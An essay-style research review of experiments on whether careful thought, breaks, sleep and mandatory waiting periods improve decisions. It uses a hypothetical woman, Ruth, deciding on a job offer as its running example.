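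A later experiment used people's own satisfaction as the measure. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), showed 43 women five posters: a Monet, a van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster in private to take home. Twenty of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons took the Monet or the van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

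A different experimenter phoned the women an average of 25 days later. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining their answers, with zero as the average, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. Yet the two groups had liked their favourite posters about equally just before choosing.

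The psychologists think people find it easier to say why a cat on a rope is funny than why they like a Monet. The women listed about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, then rated the posters in line with those reasons. In their view, the women stopped analysing the poster once they got home, forgot the reasons and went back to their usual way of looking at pictures. If this is right, a few minutes of thought led some of them away from a preference that was already fairly stable.

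The data fit this explanation only in part. Women who analysed their reasons and still chose the Monet or the van Gogh were also less satisfied than women who chose those posters without analysis (−0.10 against 0.23), and a temporary taste for cat pictures can't explain that. These subgroups are small and were formed by the women's own choices, so the gap may mean little. Wilson and colleagues also did not ask the women to choose again, so they could only conjecture from the satisfaction scores that the women's first preference had returned.

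The effect of analysing reasons seems to depend on how well people know the subject. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who analysed their reasons scored −0.54 and the others 0.21. Among women who had taken more, the scores were −0.02 and 0.14. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance, but an earlier study of political attitudes found a similar pattern. People who know a subject well tend to have beliefs that support the same judgement, so it matters less which ones they put into words.

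More thinking of the same kind might not help. In related work, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Still, Wilson and colleagues warn against treating their results as an attack on reflection. Attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not have the same effect, and people would do well to examine some feelings, such as racial prejudice. Analysis should also do little harm when people can easily state their true reasons, as they can for liking a can opener.

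Some parts of Ruth's choice are easy to put into words, like the merits of a can opener, and others are hard, like the appeal of a Monet. She can easily say what a fifth more pay would do for her, but it is harder to say how much she values dropping in on her father midweek. If she makes a list on Tuesday night, she may give those visits less weight than they will have for her in February.

### Careful thought and gut feeling

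The most direct evidence that deliberation makes preferences less stable comes from five experiments in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009). In the first, 32 students rated how attractive they found Chinese characters, then rated eight of them again about 50 minutes later. The experimenters told half the students to think hard and find clear reasons before each rating, and told the others to go by their first impression. Across the eight characters, the two ratings differed by an average of 7.85 points, out of a possible 50, for the students told to think hard and 5.83 for the others.

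The next three experiments used the same method with paintings, jelly beans and descriptions of apartments:

| What people rated | People | Seconds per item, careful / gut | Inconsistency, careful / gut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 4.6 / 2.4 | 7.85 / 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.9 / 2.3 | 3.82 / 3.09 |
| Jelly beans | 60 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 4.72 / 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 3.5 / 2.8 (all apartments) | 6.60 / 5.18 |
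| Apartments with three features | the same 90 | as above | 4.54 / 4.91 |

A third group in the jelly bean experiment, which received no instructions about how to think, scored 3.44. This suggests that careful thought made people less consistent than usual, and that going with their gut did not make them more consistent. Half the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and the students who thought carefully were no better at telling them apart. For apartments with only three features, thinking made no clear difference.

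Nordgren and Dijksterhuis propose that deliberation focuses people on one feature at a time, and that they give that feature too much weight while they attend to it. On this account, their rating changes if they focus on a different feature the next time. An earlier experiment with faces fits this explanation. People who thought about their reasons gave features such as the shape of the nose less consistent weight from one face to the next.

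There are good reasons to doubt how much these results show. The students marked their ratings on a ten-centimetre line, and the extra inconsistency averaged between 1.5 and 4 millimetres. Such small shifts may leave a person's ranking unchanged. Someone who marks every painting slightly lower the second time counts as inconsistent, even if she would still choose the same one.

The samples were also small, and the main differences in all five experiments only just passed the usual test for ruling out chance, which requires a p value of 0.05 or less. The p value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the instructions had no effect, and here it ranged from about 0.03 to 0.05. When an effect is real and the samples are large enough to detect it reliably, more than half of p values should be below 0.01. It would then be surprising for all five to be so close to 0.05,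 so luck or selective reporting may have contributed to the results. The comparison between simple and complex apartments, on which the spotlight explanation partly depends, had a p value of 0.06.

The main limitation of these experiments is that "deliberation" lasted only a few seconds. The careful students spent about two seconds longer on each Chinese character than the others. They also had no new information to find and nobody to talk to. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about what happens when people look for reasons on demand, but very little about a choice that takes four days.

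### Repairing choices that conflict

Thinking seems more useful when people have a specific mistake to correct. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard inconsistent choices as errors. In one example, a person chooses among a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, and takes the chance of $10. When only the first two are on offer, she takes the 40 per cent chance of $6. This breaks a rule that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing an option she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. The attraction effect is one way of breaking this rule.

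The experiment had three stages. In the first, 110 people, mostly students, looked at simple diagrams of six such rules and decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Their decisions could affect how much money they earned. About 85 per cent chose to follow each rule. To check that people were not just accepting any rule they saw, the researchers also included reversed rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer C to A". Only about 10 per cent accepted the reversed rules.

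In the second stage, the researchers asked people 33 questions about lotteries, chosen to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had accepted a rule as one they wanted to follow broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not accepted it. The difference could be due to chance.

In the third stage, people saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their earlier choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. In 37 per cent they changed neither, though they still said they wanted to follow the rule.

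In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) got a similar result with a problem closer to real life. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and then let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices agreed better with almost all the rules the researchers tested.

People may revise their choices to please the experimenter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) objects that such experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching". Pressure does seem to matter. When Lichtenstein and Slovic argued with students about their preference reversals, most gave in. Nielsen and Rehbeck used neutral wording and made it just as easy to drop the rule as to change the choice, and people revised less often. That makes their 47 per cent more credible evidence of what people wanted.

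A larger problem is that the experiment tested coherence more than stability. It took about an hour, so it could not show whether people would make the same revised choices a month later. However, one of the six rules does concern stability. Under this rule, a person who chooses one lottery over another will always do so. About 85 per cent of people accepted this rule too, but 46 per cent of those people then broke it by giving different answers to the same question.

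Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, which forbids cycles. They found no evidence of this for the rule about giving the same answer every time. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules, even when someone points them out. That doesn't explain the result for the same-answer rule well, since it is hard to think of a simpler rule. Perhaps people who gave two different answers were close to indifferent and saw nothing wrong with either.

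If the same holds for jobs, Ruth would probably respond if someone showed her that her rankings of the two jobs and self-employment form a cycle, because she would see that one of the three rankings has to change. Learning that she gave different answers on Tuesday and Friday might not trouble her at all.

### How a hasty choice can become a stable preference

A preference may also become stable because a person has acted on it. Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having conflicting thoughts, suggests that people like an option more after choosing it, because this eases their discomfort about what they gave up. If Ruth accepts the job on Tuesday night, she may want it more by Friday than if she had waited. Someone who asked her on both days would find a stable preference and might wrongly conclude that she had been sure from the start.

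If people rate an option higher after choosing it, that is weak evidence that the choice made them like it more. Suppose Ruth is offered a new job and slightly prefers it to her current one, but she rates both seven out of ten because her ratings are rough. She accepts the offer, and a week later she rates the new job eight and the old one seven. She may have preferred the new job by the same small margin all along and chosen it for that reason.

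To get round this, an experimenter can make people believe that they chose something they turned down. Johansson (2013) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to show them the other face as their choice. People noticed no more than a third of the switches. The experimenters later showed them the same pairs again and compared their choices. If a person comes to prefer a face because she thinks she picked it, her first choice can't have revealed that preference, because she picked the other face.

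People may look to their past choices because they don't know what an experience is worth to them. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, discuss experiments in which a person might pay 20p to avoid a particular pain and, a few minutes later, 40p to avoid the same one. Like the students who put a price on an unpleasant noise, people in these experiments may want to be consistent, and an earlier answer is one of the few guides they have.

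The strength of the effect is uncertain. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses a failed multi-laboratory replication of a related dissonance experiment. In that experiment, people write an essay against their own views and are expected to change their minds more if they feel they were free to refuse. The replication did not test choices between options. The poster study also shows a limit to the effect. The women who had analysed their reasons chose a poster and took it home, but they still ended up less satisfied than the others.

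### Why the findings differ

The people who explained their tastes and the people who repaired their choices were thinking in different ways. Someone looking for reasons to like a poster can give a plausible one that had little to do with her reaction, and none of her other choices will contradict it. Someone who sees that two of her choices conflict with a rule she accepts has a specific problem that only a few changes will solve.

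How long people spent seems to matter less. In an online version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the people who brought their choices into line with a rule did so very quickly. They needed to see the conflict, and might never have noticed it by thinking longer on their own.

Another difference is how many considerations people try to weigh. In the last of Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's experiments, 93 students rated Chinese characters after different instructions. Those told to judge by symmetry alone had an inconsistency score of 5.61, and those told to consider five features scored 7.25, although both groups took about the same time. In the kidney study, people who relied on more facts about the patients also gave less stable answers. A person who hasn't settled how much weight to give each added consideration may weigh it differently the next day.

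If Ruth chose by salary alone, she could give the same answer every day. Once she also considers her father, her colleagues and the rent, she may waver until she has decided how much each matters. If she is less sure on Wednesday than on Tuesday night, it may be because she has started to think about her father.

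## Does setting a decision aside, or sleeping on it, improve it?

Ruth could also stop thinking about the job offer on Tuesday night, go to bed and return to it on Wednesday. Psychologists call setting a problem aside and returning to it later "incubation". People who recommend it usually hope not only to rest but also to find the answer more easily afterwards, although they have not been working on it in the meantime.

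Experiments are better evidence about incubation, or setting a problem aside, than the famous stories about it. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016) points out that many of these stories are unreliable. The stories that Coleridge composed "Kubla Khan" in a dream and that the chemist Kekulé discovered the benzene ring in one turned out to be false. Graham Wallas, who named the incubation stage, drew on the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own sudden insights, but Poincaré was recalling events from nearly 30 years before.

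### How a break could help

In the usual experiment, people work on a problem, spend a few minutes on an unrelated task and then return to the problem. A comparison group works without a break for the same total time, so any advantage must come from the break. Some problems have a single solution, such as finding the word that goes with "cottage", "blue" and "mouse" ("cheese"). For others, people list as many ideas as possible, such as unusual uses for a brick.

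A break may help people forget a wrong approach. In one experiment that Gilhooly reviews, people failed to solve word problems that came with misleading hints, took a break and tried again. Those who had forgotten the hints were more likely to succeed, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely. A break also helped people who were stuck on a geometry puzzle, but it made no clear difference whether it lasted four minutes or twelve, or whether they did a crossword or leafed through newspapers. Turning to something else may be enough to help people approach a problem afresh.

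Another explanation is spreading activation. Thinking of one idea makes related ideas easier to bring to mind, and this may continue after the person's attention has moved elsewhere. Gilhooly's main evidence comes from experiments with a break straight after the instructions, before anyone has had time to get stuck. In one of his own experiments, an early break helped people think of unusual uses for objects more than a later one did. They did about as well at the anagrams and other puzzles that filled the break as people who had nothing else to think about, which suggests that they weren't secretly working on the problem.

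The review *Creativity* also lists simpler explanations for why a break might help. A rested person may do better at the problem, and something they come across may remind them of a solution. If Ruth passes an estate agent's window on Wednesday and thinks of renting a room for weekdays only, the break has helped her without her mind unconsciously working on the problem.

Sleep might help more than a waking break, because the sleeping brain reactivates recent memories, and some researchers think this lets it reorganise them and connect them with older knowledge. The evidence from puzzles is mixed. *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which people were more likely to solve a problem after sleeping than after an equal time awake. In others, which gave people ten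 or more problems at once, sleep made no difference. If that was because people had too many problems on their minds, someone with one big decision might benefit more than someone with a dozen small ones, but nobody has shown this for decisions.

### Better solutions, not better preferences

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that taking a break from a problem improved performance by an average of *d* = 0.29. Here *d* is the difference between the average scores of people who took a break and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if breaks had no effect.

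Taking a break helped more on tasks that ask for many ideas than on verbal or visual puzzles with one solution. It also helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when the break was full of demanding work. On verbal puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a somewhat larger effect. It combined 195 effects from 52 studies of creative tasks and arrived at *d* = 0.393 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533). By the same calculation as before, a person who took a break would do better than one who didn't about 61 per cent of the time. The effect depended on whether the problem came with misleading, helpful or irrelevant cues. Unlike Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis, this one found that the effect did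 not depend on how demanding the break was, so it is unclear whether an easy break, such as washing up, would help Ruth more than a demanding one, such as doing her tax return.

Both meta-analyses measure solutions and ideas. Someone who thinks of "cheese" can check that it fits all three words in the puzzle, but Ruth can't check this way whether the new job is worth living three hours from her father. We also can't learn from an experiment on finding uses for a brick whether a break would bring her closer to what she really wants.

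Incubation might still help her come up with ideas. By Wednesday she may have thought of asking for a spring start or two days a week at home. Going by the finding about preparation, this is more likely if she has already worked at the problem, which is a reason to think before asking an assistant as well as after. An assistant could suggest the same options within seconds. But it could also present the choice as a simple yes or no, and a break might then help her stop seeing it that way. These are guesses from the puzzle experiments, none of which gave people advice about a job.

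### The four-car task

In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, with Bos and other colleagues, made the bolder claim that people should think consciously about simple purchases, such as towels or oven mitts, but leave complex ones, such as houses and cars, to unconscious thought. They reported that four studies of consumer choice confirmed this. Their reasoning was that conscious thought can handle only a few considerations at once, while the unconscious mind can weigh many, provided that the person is busy with something else. Researchers call the claimed benefit the unconscious thought advantage. Dijksterhuis later worked with Nordgren on the experiments in which students rated jelly beans and paintings more consistently when they went with their gut.

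Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, describe the task that most of these experiments used:

1. People learn that they will see information about four cars with invented names: Hatsdun, Kaiwa, Dasuka and Nabusi. They are to form an impression of each.
2. They see 48 screens, each with one feature of one car, such as "Nabusi has good mileage". Each car has 12 features, and some cars have more good ones than others.
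3. For the next three minutes, half the people think carefully about the cars. The other half do an unrelated task, such as a word-search puzzle, knowing that they will have to give their opinion of the cars later.
4. Everyone picks a car. The right answer is the one with the most good features.

This measure treats all features as equally important. If someone cares only about mileage and picks the car with the best mileage, her choice may count as wrong. The task therefore tests how well people keep track of a lot of information more than whether they choose what they want. People also have to rely on memory, because the features are no longer on screen when they start thinking, whereas Ruth can reread her offer.

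Other researchers repeated the experiment dozens of times, and about half of them found the advantage. A 2008 review of 17 experiments found a clear effect in only five, which had the largest effects but the smallest samples. In 2011 a larger meta-analysis by Strick, Dijksterhuis and three colleagues, which included unpublished data, found an average effect of 0.218 in favour of distraction. They concluded that the effect was real but needed the right conditions. For example, it was larger when the choice was more complex, when people saw pictures as well as words, when each car's features were presented together, and when the distraction was a word search instead of anagrams. On this view, the failed replications had used the wrong version of the task.

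### A replication with 399 people

Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested this view in an experiment that met all the favourable conditions. Each of 399 first-year psychology students in Amsterdam chose once among four cars and once among four apartments, making one choice after thinking about it and the other after three minutes of word searches. The best option had nine good features out of 12, the two middling ones had six and the worst had three. Half the students had to think for three minutes, and the rest could stop when they were ready.

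After thinking, 58.2 per cent of the students chose the best option, compared with 61.9 per cent after the word search. The difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers counted only each student's first choice, as earlier experiments had done, the figures were 55.6 and 55.2 per cent. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, distracted people had been right 62 per cent of the time and thinkers only 31 per cent. The new data would be nearly eight times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had an effect like the one in those experiments.

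Chance may explain why so many earlier experiments found an advantage that isn't there. Each person usually made a single choice, which counted as right or wrong. This is a very rough measure of how well someone chooses, because a person who would pick the best car eight times out of ten may miss it on her only attempt. People also differ in how well they remember the features, how interested they are in cars and how hard they try. In a small experiment, chance can easily put more of the attentive people in one condition.

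The two 2006 experiments that Nieuwenstein and colleagues included had only 20 and 15 people per group. If distraction had no effect and everyone had a 50 per cent chance of picking the best car, the success rates of two groups of 20 would still differ by at least 20 percentage points in about 27 per cent of experiments, and by at least 30 points in about 8 per cent. With 200 people per group, a gap of at least 20 points would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

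Small experiments are no more likely than large ones to produce a false positive, because a proper statistical test accounts for the size of the groups. But a small experiment can pass the test only if it finds a very large difference. If journals prefer surprising results, the small experiments they publish will be the ones in which luck produced such a difference. The problem is worse, according to Nieuwenstein and colleagues, because a small experiment that finds the opposite of a famous result is hard to publish. Reviewers can object that it was too small, even if the famous experiment was no bigger.

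The published record fits this explanation. Nieuwenstein and colleagues collected 61 comparisons between distraction and deliberation, including their own. Of these, 45 showed no clear difference, 12 clearly favoured distraction and 4 clearly favoured deliberation. The 12 that favoured distraction came from the less precise studies. The average effect was 0.15 in favour of distraction. The researchers then used a method that assumes results scatter evenly around the true effect and fills in those that seem to be missing. It added ten results, and the average fell to 0.018, which is practically zero. This correction is rough, because small studies may differ from large ones for reasons other than missing results, but the experiment with 399 students had the same result without any correction.

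Gilhooly counts the 2011 meta-analysis among his evidence for unconscious work, so his case is weaker for decisions than for creative tasks. Eight published experiments on distraction went beyond the four-car task by asking people how satisfied they were with a product one to five weeks after choosing it, which is closer to what Ruth would want to know. Nieuwenstein and colleagues left these experiments out of their analysis because they wanted to compare studies that used the same kind of task.

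### Why thinking did not win either

The students who thought for three minutes did no better than those who did word searches, perhaps because they had made up their minds before the three minutes began. Students who could stop when they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who had to use the full three minutes said they had needed 37 seconds. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people formed an opinion as the features appeared, and that afterwards the distracted students remembered it while the others looked for reasons to keep it.

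*A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo et al., 2015) combined four studies in which physicians or students judged patients' cases. In the earliest, clinical psychology students made more accurate diagnoses after four minutes of a word puzzle than after four minutes of thought. The later studies found mixed results or no difference, and distraction had no reliable advantage across the 17 comparisons. Supporters of unconscious thought theory had suggested that experts would benefit most from distraction, but it seemed, if anything, to help the students and hinder the physicians. Deliberation brought no consistent benefit either. In one of the studies, physicians who could think for as long as they needed took a median of seven seconds.

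Medical cases are a better test than cars in one respect, because a diagnosis can be right or wrong whatever the doctor's tastes. But as with the four-car task, if people reach a verdict while reading, whatever they do in the next few minutes can't show how those minutes would affect someone still undecided. That matters for Ruth, because an assistant's reply contains a verdict as well as the features of the two jobs.

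### Sleep or just time?

The BBC reported the 2006 experiments under the headline "Sleep on it, decision-makers told", but the distracted people in the four-car task spent only a few minutes on puzzles before choosing and did not sleep. Whether sleep improves a choice is a separate question. Someone who decides the next morning has slept, but she has also had hours to forget things, calm down and think again. To isolate the effect of sleep, researchers need a second group that waits just as long but stays awake.

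In *Should You Sleep on It?*, Karmarkar, Shiv and Spencer (2016) ran two studies in which people read about several features of a set of products and chose one 12 hours later. Some had a night's sleep during those 12 hours, while others stayed awake. The sleep group read in the evening and chose in the morning, and the other group did the reverse, so the time of day could also have affected their choices. The researchers added groups to test this and found that the time of day could not explain the results.

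People who had slept viewed the options more positively, but they were no more confident in their choice, no more eager to buy the product they had picked and no more satisfied with it overall. If Ruth sleeps on her decision, she may like both jobs a little better and still not know which to take.

A nap doesn't seem to change preferences much either. In *Promoting subjective preferences in simple economic choices during nap*, Ai, Yin and colleagues (2018) asked 92 people what they would pay for 60 familiar snacks. Then 47 of them took a 90-minute nap while the other 45 stayed awake, and everyone named their prices again. Prices hardly changed in either group, except for the snacks whose names the researchers had quietly played while people slept. The nappers' prices for those snacks rose by about 8 per cent more than their prices for the others. When the nappers chose between a snack whose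 name had been played and one they had originally valued about the same, they took the named snack 59 per cent of the time.

Something that happens during sleep can change a preference without necessarily improving it. For example, hearing a chocolate bar's name while asleep doesn't give someone a good reason to pay more for it. *Naps Do Not Change Delay Discounting Behavior in Young Adults* also found that napping had no effect on choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later.

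### First impressions and the next day

The most encouraging evidence for waiting overnight comes from *First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024), which reports nine studies with 569 people. In a game about garage sales, people opened boxes and saw the objects inside one at a time. Most were junk, such as an old alarm clock, but a few were worth more, such as a nice lamp. Each box held 20 objects and had the same total value. The boxes differed only in whether the valuable objects came at the beginning, middle or end, or were spread evenly. People earned real money based on the boxes they chose.

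People who judged the boxes soon afterwards strongly preferred the ones that began with valuable objects. They overestimated the value of these boxes by about 10 per cent, according to Duke Today's *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it*, yet they were worse at remembering which objects inside were valuable. They seem to have kept a good impression of the boxes but forgotten the reasons for it.

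People who judged the boxes the next day no longer favoured those in which the valuable objects came first. They liked boxes with a cluster of valuable objects equally well wherever the cluster came. Sinclair told Duke Today that these choices were "more rational", which is true in that the cluster's position no longer affected them. But a preference for clusters would still be a bias, because a box with its valuable objects spread evenly was worth just as much.

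The experiments can't show that sleep is responsible, although Alison Adcock, one of the researchers, said that the brain knits an experience together overnight. Sinclair and colleagues had people judge the boxes on the same day in six studies and on the next day in two, but no group waited equally long while awake. A day of ordinary forgetting might weaken a first impression just as well. The distinction would matter to someone deciding whether to take a nap, but it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to wait until morning, because she will get both the sleep and the time.

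The remaining study is the most relevant to instant advice. People who evaluated the boxes soon after opening them still preferred the early-reward boxes later. Waiting removed the bias only if people had not already evaluated the boxes. This fits the earlier evidence that people try to be consistent with their past answers, and it suggests that an early judgement can outlast the impression that produced it.

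### What a night would do for Ruth

There is only modest evidence that tiredness distorts preferences, so it may be a weak reason to put off a late-night decision. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* (Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu, 2015) found that after a night without sleep, people's attitudes to risk and loss stayed the same, although they relied on different information when they chose. In the two experiments in *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity*, short sleep or late-night testing left most measures of decision-making unchanged. At night people did become more willing to give up money to be paid sooner, but only when the sums were medium-sized.

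A stronger reason for Ruth to wait is that the assistant's reply began with the pay and the prospects. If she goes to bed without deciding, the order in which she read the arguments may matter less by morning. If she decides at midnight to accept, she may wake up with the same preference and mistake it for a considered one. The comparison is imperfect, because Ruth is considering a career rather than a box of alarm clocks, and she had already spent thirteen hours forming her own impression of the offer. Still, it suggests that she should put off the decision as well as the email.

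Waiting until Wednesday lets her think about the job a second time, when different things may come to mind. In the earlier model of day-to-day variation, spreading the thinking over two days instead of one raises the highest possible agreement between two attempts to decide from 57 to about 64 per cent. She gains nothing in this way if she doesn't think about the job again, and she shouldn't expect her unconscious mind to weigh her father against the salary while she sleeps.

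The firm has given her until Friday, so she loses little by waiting a night, and in the morning she can look up rents and ring her father. If the firm had wanted an answer by midnight, these experiments would give her little reason to think she had chosen badly just because she hadn't slept on it.

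## Do waiting periods and guided reflection improve real decisions?

Most research on sleeping on a decision used puzzles, snacks and imaginary cars. But some governments make people wait before major decisions, such as buying a gun or having an abortion, and some clinics give patients exercises to help them work out what they want. These cases show what delay does when a mistake has serious consequences, and whether guided reflection helps more than time alone.

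A compulsory delay can change a decision in three ways. It can let an emotion fade, so that someone who wanted to send an angry letter at noon no longer wants to at six. It can give her time to remember a drawback or think of an alternative. Or it can merely deter her, by adding a second journey or another day off work. Suppose Ruth's firm made her travel to its office three times before she could accept the new job, and she gave up after the second trip. She might still prefer the new job, but someone who saw only that she had turned it down couldn't tell whether she had changed her mind.

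### An hour to think about dull work

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, tried to isolate the effect of thought. They paid 122 online workers $20 each to count the zeros in tables of ones and zeros, at about a minute per table. The workers could divide the work between two one-hour periods, but putting it off usually meant counting more tables. At the steepest rate, they could count 40 tables in the first period, 60 in the second, or some mixture. The session lasted about three hours whatever they chose, so doing the work first didn't let anyone finish early.

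The researchers compared four groups:

| Group | Learned the terms | Chose | Started work | Tables put in the first period, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | At the start | At once | At once | 30.4 |
| Wait with the terms | At the start | An hour later | After choosing | 35.4 |
| Wait without the terms | An hour later | At once | After choosing | 29.1 |
| Choice in advance | At the start | At once | An hour later | 31.6 |

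People who knew the terms while they waited an hour to choose assigned about five more tables to the first period than people who chose immediately. Waiting an hour without knowing the terms had no such effect. Choosing in advance also made little difference, although people often find it easier to be disciplined about work that starts later.

This design rules out deterrence, because everyone had to choose and nobody could avoid the work by giving up. Fading emotion is also an unlikely explanation, since counting zeros rarely provokes strong feelings. But dreading a dull job for an hour might make people want to get it over with, without making them think it through. If so, they should have moved work forward even when postponing it carried no penalty. The effect without a penalty was smaller and could have been due to chance, but it was not clearly different from the effect at the other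 rates, so dread may still have played a part.

The benefit was also small. At the steepest rate, people who chose immediately ended up with an average of 43.9 tables to count, while those who waited an hour knowing the terms ended up with 41.3, which saved them about two and a half minutes of counting.

Imas and colleagues repeated the comparison in a laboratory with 72 people, who could watch films or read during the wait but could not use their phones or talk to anyone. People who waited again assigned more work to the first period, 33.8 tables instead of 29.6. All participants then answered three trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who had waited got an average of 2.00 right, and the others 1.97. The wait affected the choice people knew about in advance but did not make them more careful in general.

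In a third experiment, 258 customers at a small grocery in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, each received a coupon for flour. Some could redeem it for one bag immediately, while others had to wait until the next day to redeem it for one bag. In both groups, the coupon gained a bag for each further day customers kept it, up to five bags. Of those who could redeem it immediately, 25 per cent took only one bag, compared with 9 per cent of those who had to wait.

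Yet the customers who had to wait probably did not end up with more flour. Among customers who redeemed their coupons after the earliest date, those in the waiting group did so 0.73 days sooner than the others. Even if all the later redeemers in the other group got all five bags, the averages would be 4.00 bags without the wait and 3.98 with it. If they got fewer than five, the waiting group's average would be even further below the other group's.

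The researchers explain the 0.73 days by noting that the least patient customers in the other group had already redeemed their coupons, while many such customers in the waiting group had not. But these customers would make up only about 16 of every 91 people in the waiting group who kept their coupons, and they could have redeemed them at most three days sooner than the rest, so they account for no more than about half a day. The wait may have stopped people from taking the first bag without making them more patient afterwards. The researchers also acknowledge that customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, so some may have taken the flour to save a trip.

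### Anger and unfair offers

Emotion matters more in the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second person, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders often reject low offers, apparently because they would rather give up a little money than accept an insult.

In *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010), 168 students played an ultimatum game over €10. All of them spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire, some between the offer and the responder's decision and others after the decision. Responders who decided straight away accepted none of the €1 offers and 16 per cent of the €2 offers. Those who filled in the questionnaire first accepted 66 per cent of the €1 offers and 75 per cent of the €2 offers. These percentages are based on small numbers, since only half the students were responders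 and only some of them got low offers.

The most likely explanation for this result is that the students' anger faded, although the experiment did not measure anger. Deterrence can't explain it, because accepting took no more effort than rejecting. Reflection is a less likely explanation, because the students had little time to think about the offer while they answered questions, some of which resembled those in an intelligence test.

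A longer wait does not always have a larger effect. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment with a 24-hour break. The break made people less likely to reject unfair offers when they played for tickets in a lottery with several big prizes, but it made no difference when they played for cash.

It is also unclear whether the calmer decision is the better one. A responder who accepts €1 gains €1, but Grimm and Mengel calculate that proposers did best by offering €5 to people who could answer at once and only €1 to people who had to wait. Being quick to take offence can protect people from bad offers, and they may endorse this tendency on reflection. If the firm had offered Ruth a humiliating salary, she might have made a better decision while irritated on Tuesday than once she was resigned to it on Friday.

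### Waiting for a gun

The case for delay is strongest when a passing emotion could lead to an irreversible act. Several American states make gun buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before taking the gun home. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) estimates the effect of these laws between 1970 and 2014. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes over the same years in other states. If the homicide rate fell by 3 per 100,000 in a state with a new law and by 2 in states without one, this method would attribute the extra fall of 1 to the law.

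One study found that waiting periods for buying guns reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent. States may adopt such laws at the same time as other measures against violence, so the researchers also looked at 1994 to 1998, when the federal Brady Act imposed a waiting period on 19 states that had not chosen one. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17 per cent, while the estimate for gun suicides was 6 per cent. But the main suicide result did not hold up when the researchers allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state.

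Other researchers are more certain about suicides than homicides. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* describes an analysis of 1990 to 2013 that found fewer gun suicides but no effect on homicides. *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from the social science data archive ICPSR, reports that Arnold and Priestley found in 2025 that waiting periods cut gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by 2 per cent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. This supports the idea that the laws work by delaying access to a gun, because people who live near such a state can avoid the delay.

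Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used records from 1959 to 2019 and found a larger fall in gun suicides, of 12 per cent. Each additional day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides. However, some of their estimates are hard to reconcile. They report falls of 37 per cent among white people and 40 per cent among people aged 55 and over, although these groups account for most gun suicides and the overall fall was only 12 per cent. When states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6 per cent. A law about buying guns should have little effect on these suicides, so something else had probably changed in the same states.

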